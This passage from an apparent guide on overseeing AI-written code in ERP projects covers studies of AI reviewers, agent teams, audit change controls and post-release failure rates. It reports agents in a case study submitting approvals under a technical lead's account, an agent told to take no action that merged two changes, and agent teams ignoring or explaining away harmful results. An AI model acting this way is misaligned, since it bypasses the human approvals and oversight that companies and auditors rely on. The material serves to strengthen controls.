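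In one case, an agent reported that it had cut the time for an appointment calendar calculation from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new speed test, and another approved the change. The project merged it about an hour after the agent submitted it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

The maintainers' decisions may still have been better than chance. Qi and colleagues also reran 23 changes that projects had rejected and confirmed only 6 of the claimed improvements. They used a simpler procedure for the rejected changes, so the comparison with accepted changes is weak. Acceptance was associated mainly with the agent's earlier record in the repository, and including tests or measurements in the change made no detectable difference.

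An ERP team could easily approve a change that speeds up a billing run on the same basis. The reviewer should ask for a comparison of the old and new output on recorded invoices, including unusual ones such as credit notes, because a faster run that drops a few invoices is worse than the slow one.

### What AI reviewers do and what they miss

An AI reviewer is usually a language model that receives the edited lines and the description of the change. More capable ones can also search the rest of the code and run it. AI reviewers return comments, and some also give a verdict that can block the merge. A team can start one automatically for every change and get the result within minutes, so it is an obvious way to deal with a long queue of changes awaiting review.

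AI reviewers write different comments from people. According to Zhong and colleagues, over 95% of AI reviewers' comments proposed an improvement to the code or reported a defect. AI reviewers rarely asked what the change was for. Developers adopted 16.6% of the replacement code that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of people's suggestions.

Some of the 83% of AI suggestions that developers didn't adopt were still useful. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected suggestions to which someone had responded. In 24% of them, the developer fixed the problem in a different way. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% and unnecessary in another 16.4%. The data end in November 2025, and newer tools may do better.

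*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review agents on 584 changes, each known to have introduced a bug. The strongest of the eight agents found about a third of the bugs, and Google's commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. These are difficult cases, because human reviewers had either missed the bug or not reviewed the change before the project merged it.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested newer models on a problem close to the invoice retry. They selected 90 agent-written fixes for Django, a web framework, that had all passed the ordinary tests. They used stronger tests and some manual checking to classify 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models then reviewed every fix at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could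 read and run the whole code base and write their own tests, but they didn't see the stronger tests used to classify the fixes.

| Reviewer | Wrong fixes accepted at low effort | Wrong fixes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, although the difference for Sonnet could be due to chance. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected correct fixes in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%) and wrong fixes in 205 of 495 (41%).

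A small false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when most changes are correct. Suppose 100 of 600 changes are wrong. Among Django fixes that had passed the ordinary tests, roughly that proportion failed the stronger ones. At the average rates, the AI reviewer would reject 41 of the wrong changes and 43 of the 500 correct ones, so a developer checking the rejections would find a real error about half the time. The reviewer would approve the other 59 wrong changes.

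That would be a good result for an extra check, but not if it were the only check. Each review cost an average of about nine cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku. Catching 41 errors for less than $60 is worthwhile even if people have to sort out 43 false alarms.

Shen and colleagues caution that for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. Without those 32, the experiment no longer supports a benefit from higher effort for any of the three models. The company behind the study also develops a tool that puts an AI review before every merge, although these results do little to promote it.

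The experiment probably makes AI review look easier than it is in an ERP project. Each reviewer had a written description of the problem and could run the full software. An AI reviewer given only the interface's code can't inspect the ledger and may not have the company's rule about shipping fees. A team can make the AI more likely to catch errors by giving it the specification and access to a test system.

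*CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares the suggestions of 25 AI review tools on GitHub with what developers then do. A tool that reports only obvious mistakes will raise few false alarms but miss a lot, while one that comments on everything will find more mistakes but waste more time. Tools vary widely in this balance, so their ranking depends on how much weight is given to missed errors and to false alarms. For a program that pays suppliers, missed errors should count for more.

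*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tests code review over several rounds, in which the author revises the code and the reviewer must track which problems remain. It reports high rates of both missed defects and false alarms. A team should therefore run a new, complete review of the final version rather than rely on the AI reviewer to track its earlier objections.

### When the reviewer and the author use the same model

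If the same model writes and reviews the retry, it may assume both times that a timeout means a lost message, which would make the review much less useful. Suppose one AI reviewer catches 40 of 100 wrong changes, and a second would also catch 40 of the 100. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer catches 24 of the remaining 60, bringing the total to 64. If both miss the same changes, the total stays at 40.

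None of the studies here measures how often an author and a reviewer miss the same problems when both use the same model. Self-review seems common, though. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations that agents started about agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

The experiments on agents' tests suggest that a new session helps, while a different model is no guarantee of better results.

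A new session doesn't remove what a model learned in training, however. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write some of the official Django fixes from memory, and found that better recall was associated with accepting more wrong fixes. The result is exploratory and unlikely to apply directly to a company's private ABAP code, but it shows that a reviewer's training can affect its verdicts even when it has no information about the author's session.

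A team can test whether AI reviewers miss the same faulty changes by giving two or three of them perhaps 30 past changes from its own code that turned out to be wrong, without showing them the later corrections. If the reviewers miss mostly the same changes, adding another AI reviewer won't help much, and the missed changes show where people should look.

### Agents in teams check less

Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents, some of which write code while others review it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) found that such teams can be less careful than a single agent using the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It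 couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and almost zero with two less capable models. In another task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, so a stronger model isn't consistently better or worse in a team.

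In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data. They therefore found harmful results less often, and when they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. These differences in testing, finding and fixing accounted for about 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of it in the news task.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the project manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The best results came from putting one agent in charge of safety, with permission to edit any file, and having the project manager write a safety requirements document before dividing up the work.

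The same thing could happen with an ERP interface. One agent reads orders from the web shop, another converts the quantities and a third creates the sales order. Each part can pass its review while an order for ten boxes of chairs still becomes an order for ten chairs, because nobody has followed an order through all three steps. Someone should be responsible for running complete orders through the interface and should be able to change any part of it. An agent can do this, but a person from sales would be better at judging the result.

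The experiment used only Claude models and tasks with deliberately conflicting goals. An ordinary interface has no such conflict, so the gap may be smaller there. But a project under pressure has a similar conflict between finishing by the cutover and getting the invoices right.

### Spending human review by risk

A team that can't read every change should decide which ones people will read before the queue builds up. The most useful criterion is what the program can do if it is wrong. The size of a change is a poor guide, since one line can redirect every supplier payment, and so is the agent's description. The following rules would suit many ERP projects:

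| What the program can do | Human review | What the author must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Post to the ledger, pay, ship, change access rights or show personal data | Full review before release by someone who knows the process | Test postings, with expected results from the department concerned |
| Write data that other programs use | Review of the affected fields and the programs that read them | A comparison of old and new output |
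| Change a label, layout or harmless report | A random sample | Passing tests and an AI review |

A change belongs in the highest row that fits any program it affects. If a shared function rounds prices for both a report and the invoices, a change to it needs a full review. Changes meant to leave the program's behavior the same, such as tidying up code or making it faster, should follow the same rule. So should tests, because a wrong expected result can leave an error in the program undetected for years.

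Many reviewers already work roughly like this. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, respondents said whether they would probably accept a change without further explanation if its tests passed:

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructured code with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
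| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Access control and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Respondents answered the question about people's changes first, and the question about AI changes was worded slightly differently, so the effect of AI authorship may be smaller than the table suggests. Their caution about restructured code seems justified, given how often the merged changes that Qi and colleagues reran had altered a program's behaviour. A third of those who proposed specific team rules wanted the evidence submitted with a change to depend on the type of change. For example, a change to a large database table would come with the table's size and instructions for undoing the change.

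Agarwal and colleagues found that, among open-source projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes and 41% of their restructuring changes had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Maintainers seem to choose what to review based on risk, but they treat test and restructuring changes as safer than they are.

The case for risk-based review rests mainly on experience and on the limited hours available for reviewing. In the blog posts and forum discussions that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, developers say that risk-based rules also shorten the review queue and that requiring people to review everything lengthens it. The researchers present these opinions as hypotheses for others to test. None of the studies here compares the damage from missed errors under the two kinds of rule.

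There are also good arguments against it. People may put a change in the wrong row, and nobody will notice if the lowest row gets no human review. Many developers warn that a team gradually stops understanding code it doesn't read. The person who has to repair an interface after the cutover may then be seeing its code for the first time, and will be a worse reviewer of the next change to it.

Reading a random sample of the low-risk changes solves part of this problem. In the earlier example of a team that receives 60 changes a day, the four reviewers have time for the 20 risky ones and 10 of the other 40. If they choose those 10 at random, and resist the temptation to pick the shortest, they can estimate how many of the unread changes are faulty. After 15 working days, they will have read 150 of 600 low-risk changes. If all 150 are fine, probably less than 2% of the other 450 are faulty,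 which is at most about nine changes. If the reviewers find several serious errors, the team has sorted its changes badly and should move some types of change to a higher row.

This estimate counts only errors that the reviewers would notice, so they should read the sample carefully against the specification. Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies have auditors question developers about their work without AI assistance. They haven't tested the idea yet, but the team could also try it on a few of the sampled changes. Fifteen minutes would be enough, for example, to ask the developer of the invoice retry what happens if the ERP system posts the invoice but responds late.

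## Approval records and release controls

Months after the wholesaler's team releases its invoice retry, an auditor may ask who approved the change and whether its tests had passed by the time of approval. The auditor probably won't read the code, but will want evidence that nobody can change programs like this one without authorization, testing and approval, because the company's revenue figure depends on them.

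### Why auditors care about program changes

Every year, companies listed in the US have to assess their internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep serious errors and fraud out of the accounts. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on these controls under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of listed companies. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error, roughly one big enough to matter to investors, the company has a material weakness and can't call its controls effective. This holds even if no such error has occurred, so a team can't excuse missing approvals by showing that the invoices were correct.

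Many of the controls are programs. In a three-way match, for example, the ERP system compares each supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the goods received, and blocks the payment if they differ by more than a set tolerance. The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) explains that an auditor can test this in SAP by trying one case that should pass and one that should exceed the tolerance.

Under AS 2201, the auditor can rely on that test again the next year if the matching program hasn't changed and the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. If an agent has edited the program, even just to tidy it up, the auditor can no longer assume that the old result holds. If the controls over changes are weak, the auditor may have to retest every automated control in the system.

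The SEC, the US securities regulator, lists program changes among the areas management may need to evaluate. Management can leave out IT controls that are not relevant to financial reporting. The PCAOB's *AS 2110* gives auditors a similar list, which includes unauthorized program changes and IT staff with more access than their duties require.

One unapproved change isn't necessarily a material weakness. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite an occasional lapse, and a second control can compensate for a weak one if it is precise enough. For the wholesaler's duplicate invoices, a daily reconciliation by invoice number would be precise enough.

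Service providers face a related audit called SOC 2, in which an accountant reports on a provider's controls for its customers. A company that runs the link between a web shop and an ERP system might need one. Criterion CC8.1 of the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), requires the provider to authorize, design, document, test, approve and implement changes to software, data, infrastructure and procedures in a way that meets its objectives. The accompanying "points of focus" put authorization before development, and testing and approval before implementation.

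The AICPA revised these points of focus in 2022 without changing the criteria, according to the accounting firm EY (2022). Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* summarizes one revision as a rule that nobody may approve or test their own work. Read literally, this would rule out releasing code tested only by the agent that wrote it. But a point of focus describes the features of a good control, and CC8.1 itself doesn't require a second reader for every change. The provider chooses its controls and must show that it follows them.

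### Separation of duties in Git and in SAP

Git has no built-in approvals, so separation of duties depends on the platform that hosts the code. On GitHub, an administrator can protect the main branch so that a change can be merged only after another account has approved it and certain tests have passed. The administrator can also have GitHub cancel an approval if someone later edits the change, and can apply the rules to administrators too.

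Permission to deploy code also needs limits. ISACA's *Azure DevOps Access Roles and Permissions*, written for IT auditors, warns that ordinary contributors must not administer the pools of machines that run builds and deployments. A developer with that role could put code into production.

SAP relies more on separate systems and user rights. Companies normally lock the production system against direct edits. A developer may have the right to release a transport but not to import it into production. SAP's transport software has an optional approval step before import, and many companies add a tool that links each transport to a ticket and named approvers.

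If a reviewer approves a transport before its release, a developer or agent can still edit the programs in it. The final approval should therefore come after the release and before the import into production. An auditor might then look for this evidence:

| Auditor's question | Evidence on GitHub | Evidence in SAP |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone authorize the work? | A ticket linked to the pull request | A ticket that names the transport |
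| Did the tests pass in time? | The test result for the merged version | Test records for the released transport |
| Did someone else approve it? | The review, with its time and version | The approval, dated between release and import |
| Could the author have released it alone? | Branch rules and deployment rights | Rights to release and import transports |

GitHub and SAP can both confirm that two accounts took part, but if an agent uses one of those accounts, this does not show that two people did.

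### Bashi AI's 71 approvals

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) measured how often this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji is its technical lead and works with two engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and chose approval by someone other than the change's author as its evidence for CC8.1.

Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. These sessions wrote changes, reviewed the engineers' changes, submitted approvals and merged code, mostly through Manji's GitHub account. The engineers also used agents, and no agent had its own account.

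The team merged 786 changes between July 21 and October 16, 2026, and Manji attributes 657 of them (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker. The other 428 were unmarked but came from Manji's account. Where session transcripts survived for unmarked changes from that account, they showed that an agent had opened 96.5% of them.

To find out whether the approval rule had worked, Manji applied a test to every merged change except 63 from a bot that updates software libraries. A change passes if two things happened before the merge:

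- An account other than the author's approved it, and that approval was still valid.
- The required automated check finished successfully.

The approval and the passing check must both refer to the exact version that the team merged. Suppose an engineer approves a change to the invoice retry code at 2:00, an agent edits it at 2:05, and the team merges it at 2:10. The change doesn't meet the requirement because the engineer approved the earlier version. A check that passes at 2:15 doesn't count either, because it can't have influenced the decision to merge.

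| Period in 2026 | Merged changes | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up, to September 27 | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from October 3 | 273 | 267 |
| Merges to the main branch in the enforced period | 263 | 263 |

During the set-up period, the automated check passed in time for 379 of the 391 changes, so nearly all the failures were due to approvals. After October 3, the rule held for every change that entered the main branch.

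Yet in 71 of those 263 merges (27%), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried markers of agent use by the engineer. GitHub records these 57 as engineers' changes approved by the technical lead, although an agent helped write each change and another agent submitted the approval.

Manji made some of the decisions on the 71 changes and had an agent pass them on, but left others to the agents and kept no record of which were which. It is therefore impossible to tell how many of the 71 were unreviewed. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

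The remaining 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and couldn't check whether agents had submitted any of those approvals too.

Such records would be a problem in an audit of financial reporting, because AS 2201 requires auditors to determine whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do so, and here nobody can say who performed it. Asking the technical lead wouldn't be enough, because the standard treats inquiry as the weakest kind of evidence and doesn't accept it on its own.

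The six failures in the enforced period show why it matters which version was approved. An agent had split a user interface redesign into eight changes, each built on the one before. An engineer approved all eight, and on October 14 an agent merged seven of them within 58 seconds, each into the working branch below it. Each merge altered the next change, so six were merged with approvals for an older version, and their checks started 8 to 11 minutes after the merge.

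The company's rule didn't cover working branches, and the combined change got a new approval and a new check before it entered the main branch. That approval covered 1,325 lines in 56 files. GitHub can't show whether the engineer read the combined change as carefully as its separate parts.

Even an automated check can leave a misleading record. On October 1, a script recorded four merges as passing when three had failed the required check and the fourth had not started it. The script had read a summary status instead of that check's result, and the team has since corrected it.

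### What the engineers meant by "approved"

Manji also asked the two engineers how they reviewed agents' changes. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence that they had read and understood every changed line at 3 and 4. They were less sure whether a change from a colleague's account had been prepared by the colleague or by an agent, and rated their confidence at 2 and 3.

The engineer with the lower ratings uses agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the findings, edits the text and decides whether to approve. Manji points out that someone who reviews by checking an agent's findings may miss the same problems as the agent.

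Both engineers said review had been useful when they compared the change with something outside the edited lines. One ran a test five times locally and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated check. The other mentioned trying boundary values, the largest and smallest inputs a program should accept. Both saw little value in reading the edits alone or confirming what the automated checks already showed.

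In two cases, an engineer approved a change on the condition that the author fix a figure that could be wrong but look valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should request changes and withhold approval until the author has met it. The same applies in an ERP project, where "approved, if sales confirms the box size" could let wrong quantities through.

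The two people were answering their manager's questions, so their answers may be more favorable than the truth. They still help explain the record. An approval at Bashi AI could mean that an engineer had read most of the code, that an engineer had checked an agent's findings, or that an agent had submitted the approval on its own judgment. A company should write down what its approvals mean before an auditor asks.

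### Separate identities and protected settings

The shared credentials also allowed agents to suspend the approval rule itself. Separate accounts and restricted permissions would address this, but Bashi AI had tried only some of the remedies that Manji sets out:

| Remedy | Status at Bashi AI |
|---|---|
| Give each agent role its own account | Planned |
| Count approvals only from listed people | Planned |
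| Let only people change the protection settings | Planned |
| Have someone other than the last editor approve the latest version | Planned |
| Record which session acted and on whose decision | Session labels planned; full decision record proposed |
| Cancel approvals when the code changes | In use on the main and production branches |
| Have merge tools read the required check for the exact version | In use after the October 1 error |
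| Rerun the test on all merged changes regularly | Done once, for the study |

The approval rule has to accept only people, even when agents have separate accounts, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. One way to do this is to list people as the code owners and require an owner's approval. Agents can still comment, so the person who decides can see their findings.

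Approvals have to be recorded through a channel that agents can't use. If an agent writes "approved by the technical lead" in a log, the log only shows what the agent wrote. An approval that the technical lead gives from an account no agent can access is much better evidence.

Written instructions restrict agents less reliably than permissions do. In August, Manji started an agent for research and told it to take no action, but it merged two changes. Of the 45 standing corrections that Manji later gave to agents, only three were fully enforced by technical controls, and 35 existed only as text.

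For ABAP, a team could give the agent its own SAP user, with the right to edit and test certain packages but not to release or import transports. But a shared agent user, unlike an agent on a developer's own logon, may have access that the developer lacks, so the team should keep the agent's rights narrow and record in the ticket which developer assigned the task.

An ERP team also has to decide whether the developer who assigned a task to a coding agent may approve the result. According to Manji, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval when the agent is GitHub's own. This seems right for changes that can post to the ledger, since the developer chose the task and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it. But since September 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count towards the required number. A team that wants a person's approval should check this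 setting.

Cancelling outdated approvals creates extra work. After September 27, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI, and in 29 of those cases somebody had only brought the change up to date with the main branch. One engineer said approving such a change again took almost no effort. But if reapproval becomes a habit, a reviewer may not notice when the code really has changed, so it helps if the tool shows what is different since the last approval.

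### Emergency changes at the cutover

If an interface stops on the night of the cutover, the company will want to fix it before a full review can take place. CC8.1's points of focus include a process for authorizing, testing and approving urgent changes, and the FFIEC's *Emergency Modifications*, older guidance from US bank regulators, describes such a process. In that process, the company uses a shortened request and approval before the change, then completes the evaluation and documentation as soon as possible afterwards. If it can't test the change fully first, it needs a backup and a prepared way to undo the change.

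During Manji's transition period, 17 merges went into the main or production branch without meeting the rule, 16 of them under a recorded emergency change. The team later approved 13 of the 17 but never approved the other four. Manji expects an auditor to treat a late approval under a recorded procedure differently from no approval at all.

An ERP team could avoid such gaps by naming the people who may declare an emergency and setting a deadline for the full review of each emergency change. Agents shouldn't be able to declare one, because they could then get around any rule that blocked them. If half the changes in the last week before the cutover are declared emergencies, the team is using the emergency procedure to skip its review queue.

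### Whether agents make old weaknesses worse

These weaknesses predate AI agents. Managers have long shared passwords with their assistants, and people have long approved things they hadn't read. The accounting firm KPMG lists poor change management and excessive user privileges among the causes of material weaknesses, without reference to AI. In 2018, ISACA's *Speeding Up Software Delivery With Effective Change Management* addressed how to reconcile fast releases with auditors' reliance on reviews, approvals and separation of duties.

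Manji agrees that agents did not create a new kind of control failure. A company can therefore use familiar remedies, and it can hardly blame the AI for an account that had permission to approve changes, merge them and alter the rules.

Agents can use a weak control far more often than people would. At Bashi AI, three people and their agents put 263 changes into the main branch in two weeks. A human assistant who had to approve 71 changes in a manager's name would probably have asked whether this was allowed, but at Bashi AI approving changes in someone else's name was the intended routine. Most of the approval commands ran a script that approved a change if its checks had passed. Unless a person had made the decision, such an approval added only an AI's review to those checks.

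The study has no comparable period without agents, so it can't show how much worse they made things. Manji also directed the agents, managed the engineers, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with AI assistance. No auditor has assessed the evidence. Bashi AI doesn't run an ERP project, so the 27% isn't an estimate for ERP teams, which may have more people available to approve changes. But the identity problem applies to any system where an agent works under a person's logon, including SAP.

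### Guidance from auditors and vendors in 2026

The main new guidance is *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) from COSO, which publishes a widely used internal control framework. It recommends treating AI output as claims that need validation, giving every AI tool a named owner, and controlling prompts and similar settings as strictly as other system settings. For a coding agent, those settings would include the standing instructions it reads before each task.

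COSO deliberately leaves out ordinary change management and separation of duties in ERP systems, but says both remain necessary. In one of its examples, a programmer has AI write code and then reviews it, so someone else would still have to approve the release.

Accounting and consulting firms have started to fill in the details:

- Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends matching review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use, much like the risk-based rules for human review.
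- EY interprets COSO's guidance as a call for evidence of how AI influenced a decision, recorded at the time. Bashi AI lacked exactly this for its 71 approvals.
- Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) would include an agent in the controls over financial reporting if it performs or supports a control, or can affect a significant account. An agent that submits approvals for ERP changes would qualify, and so, probably, would one that edits an invoice interface.

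According to KPMG (2026), most finance leaders consider AI that supports a person's decision manageable, but see AI that carries out controls by itself as a challenge for current audit frameworks. KPMG adds that some early adopters have AI write code to improve auditability. This makes sense because a finished program normally gives the same answer each time, whereas a language model may not. An auditor can test the program once and rely on the result, as with the three-way match, but only if the company controls later changes to the program.

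ERP customers often rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an auditor examines a provider's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the risks of agents that come with the ERP system. A customer who switches on such an agent therefore has to check what the report covers and who is responsible for any risks it leaves out.

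SAP's own development may change in the same direction. In June 2026, its chief executive, Christian Klein, said that within three to four years there might be nobody developing software inside SAP. ERP Today's *SAP Says AI Could Replace Its Coders* suggests that customers should ask vendors how AI-assisted development affects release quality, security review and accountability for support. The answers will help with the vendor's code, but a company has to produce the approval records for its own interfaces and custom code. It should agree on the contents of those records with its auditor before the cutover because, as Manji found, nobody can reconstruct the decisions afterwards.

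## How often agent-written code fails after release

Nobody knows how often agent-written changes fail in production after they are approved. Several large studies have compared AI-written and human-written code. Depending on the study and the agent, the AI-written code has half as many problems as human-written code or almost twice as many. The results differ mainly because the studies count different things, few of which are failures in production.

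### What each measure misses

The wholesaler's invoice retry posted 50 invoices twice in one day, but most of the usual measures would treat it as a successful change:

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | Does the retry count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review findings | Problems that a person or AI reviewer reports | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | Only if the reviewer opens the send function |
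| Static warnings | Code patterns that often cause trouble | Wrong business rules | No |
| Build failures | Changes that don't compile or that fail automated tests | Anything the tests don't check | No |
| Reverts | Changes that somebody later undoes | Errors that somebody corrects with a new edit | Probably not |
| Later fixes | Corrections to recently changed code | Errors that nobody has found yet | Yes, once somebody notices the duplicates |
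| Production incidents | Failures that somebody reports as incidents | Errors that don't disrupt anyone's work | Perhaps |

A developer would probably fix the retry rather than revert it, because reverting would bring back the clerk's error list. If the accounts department quietly cancels the duplicate invoices, there may be no incident report either.

Most build failures and review findings occur before release. A high count means more work for the team, but it can also mean that the checks are catching errors that would otherwise reach production.

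The failure rate also depends on what researchers divide by. An agent that converts ten programs and gets one wrong has a failure rate per change of 100% if it submits them together, but 10% if it submits them separately. Leith also points out that studies based on commit history measure only the errors left after the agent's own testing.

The number of failures can rise even when the failure rate falls, if a team releases enough extra changes. Suppose an ERP team used to release 100 changes a month, of which 5% failed, so it had five failures. With agents it releases 250 changes a month, of which 3% fail, so it has seven or eight. If each failure takes two working days to repair, repairs take about 15 days a month instead of 10, and the people doing them are often the same people who review new changes. The failure rate would have to fall to 2% to keep the number of failures at five.

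Similarly, at the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that were reverted fell, but the number of reverts per developer rose. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, and the company reviewed its quality and reliability controls in response, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). If the share of Spotify's changes that failed had stayed the same, the number of failures would also have more than doubled.

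### More problems before release, fewer reverts after it

The most detailed measurements come from Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google (2026). Their paper, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, covers 3.52 million changes from April 2025 to April 2026 at a large company that they don't name. The company's editing tools recorded whether AI or a person had produced each piece of code, so the researchers didn't have to guess from the finished program. By March 2026, AI accounted for about 69% of the code of known origin in major languages, up from 29% in April 2025. The "AI" category includes simple autocomplete as well as agents.

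For the quality comparisons, the researchers looked only at C++, a language that companies use where speed matters:

| Measure | AI-written changes compared with human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Review comments that the author must resolve before release | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Build failures | About 1.3 times |
| Errors found by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as misuse of memory | About 1.3 times |
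| Reverts | About 0.9 times |

The paper is inconsistent about build failures, reporting "consistently higher initial instability" for AI-written code in its results section but calling the build failure rate "comparable" in its summary. If 10 of every 100 human-written changes failed to build, about 13 of every 100 AI-written ones would. The difference is modest, but a person or an agent has to deal with the extra failures.

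These ratios aren't adjusted for the size of the change. The median AI-written change had 89 lines and the median human-written one had 33, so the AI-written changes had far more code that could go wrong. If the averages differ by as much as the medians, AI-written code had fewer build failures and comments per line. Counts per line are a better measure of code quality than counts per change, which are more useful for estimating a reviewer's workload.

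The researchers did count static warnings per line. By that measure, AI-written code also did slightly better on correctness and safety, with warnings at 0.94 times the human rate, but worse on wasted computing resources, at 1.23 times. Among the correctness warnings, those about numbers and conversions between number types, which can cause rounding errors, were 1.25 times as common in AI-written code. They were a small part of the total but could matter in ERP work.

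The lower revert rate is encouraging, but it describes code that had passed this company's reviews and tests. Developers had to resolve almost twice as many objections to AI-written changes before they could release them. A team that releases agents' changes unread can't expect the same result. The reliability measures also left out production incidents and later bug fixes, so an error that someone fixed with a new edit wouldn't show up in the 0.9 figure.

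Some of the cost appeared only in production. Over the year, the computing cost of functions written mostly by AI grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mostly by people, a difference of about 5%. Memory cost grew to nearly 1.36 times its starting level for the AI functions and 1.25 times for the others, a difference of about 8%.

Tran and colleagues trace this partly to programming style. AI-written code contained about twice as many loops and made less use of shared libraries, which are already optimized. An ABAP program with a similar fault might look up the prices for 10,000 order lines one at a time instead of fetching them all in one query. The prices would be right and nobody would revert the change, but the nightly run might no longer finish by morning.

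The researchers found no clear link between how long a review took or how many rounds it had and whether inefficient code survived. In an experiment with 50 functions, telling the model which kinds of inefficiency to avoid reduced the relevant warnings by 11%.

### Reverts differ by agent

Agents from different companies can have very different revert rates. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 changes in public GitHub repositories, 33,596 of them by five commercial agents and the rest by people. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan followed those that projects merged for 90 days:

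| Author | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only the rates for Codex and Devin differed from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain. The sample for Claude Code is so small that its true rate could be well above or below the human rate.

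The five agents together had a revert rate of about 7.7%, compared with 11.5% for humans, but this average is misleading because Codex supplied three quarters of the changes. Without Codex, the agents' rate rises to about 13%, slightly higher than the human rate.

Codex's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. The human changes all come from 810 repositories, where agents submitted 9,750 changes in total. The table contains 17,756 Codex changes, so at least 8,000 of them come from other repositories, with no human changes to compare them with. Those repositories may have had easier work or fewer people checking for mistakes.

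The method of finding reverts is also approximate. Kraishan looked for later commits that touched a change's most heavily edited file and had messages that sounded like a revert. This misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without saying so, and it may include reverts of someone else's edit to the same file. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing authors than for estimating how often changes fail.

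Kraishan also counted all later commits to the most heavily edited file and divided that count by the size of the original change. No agent did clearly worse than people on this measure, and Claude Code did best. But Claude Code's median change had 495 lines, roughly eight times as many as most of the others, so almost any amount of later work would look small by comparison.

### Warnings in the code

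A static warning can stay in a program for years without anything going wrong, so *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked what happened to warnings after the merge. The researchers ran automatic checks on the code before and after each of 302,579 commits that five AI coding tools had written or helped to write in 6,299 public repositories. About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code.

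The 22.7% is a share of the issues, not of the AI-written code or the commits. Of all the issues introduced, 89.3% were "code smells", which make a program harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. An unused variable is a typical example. Only 1,650 commits, about one in 180, introduced something that the tools classed as a correctness error.

Most of these correctness errors were uses of undefined names. Python raises such an error only when it runs the line containing the name. In one project, Devin wrote code that passed on an undefined value called "cache", and a maintainer fixed it 42 days later. The ABAP and AL compilers normally reject undefined names, so these errors would rarely reach production in ERP code written in those languages.

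Some code smells matter more in ERP work than the term "smell" suggests. The most common, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every kind of error, which can hide a rejected invoice.

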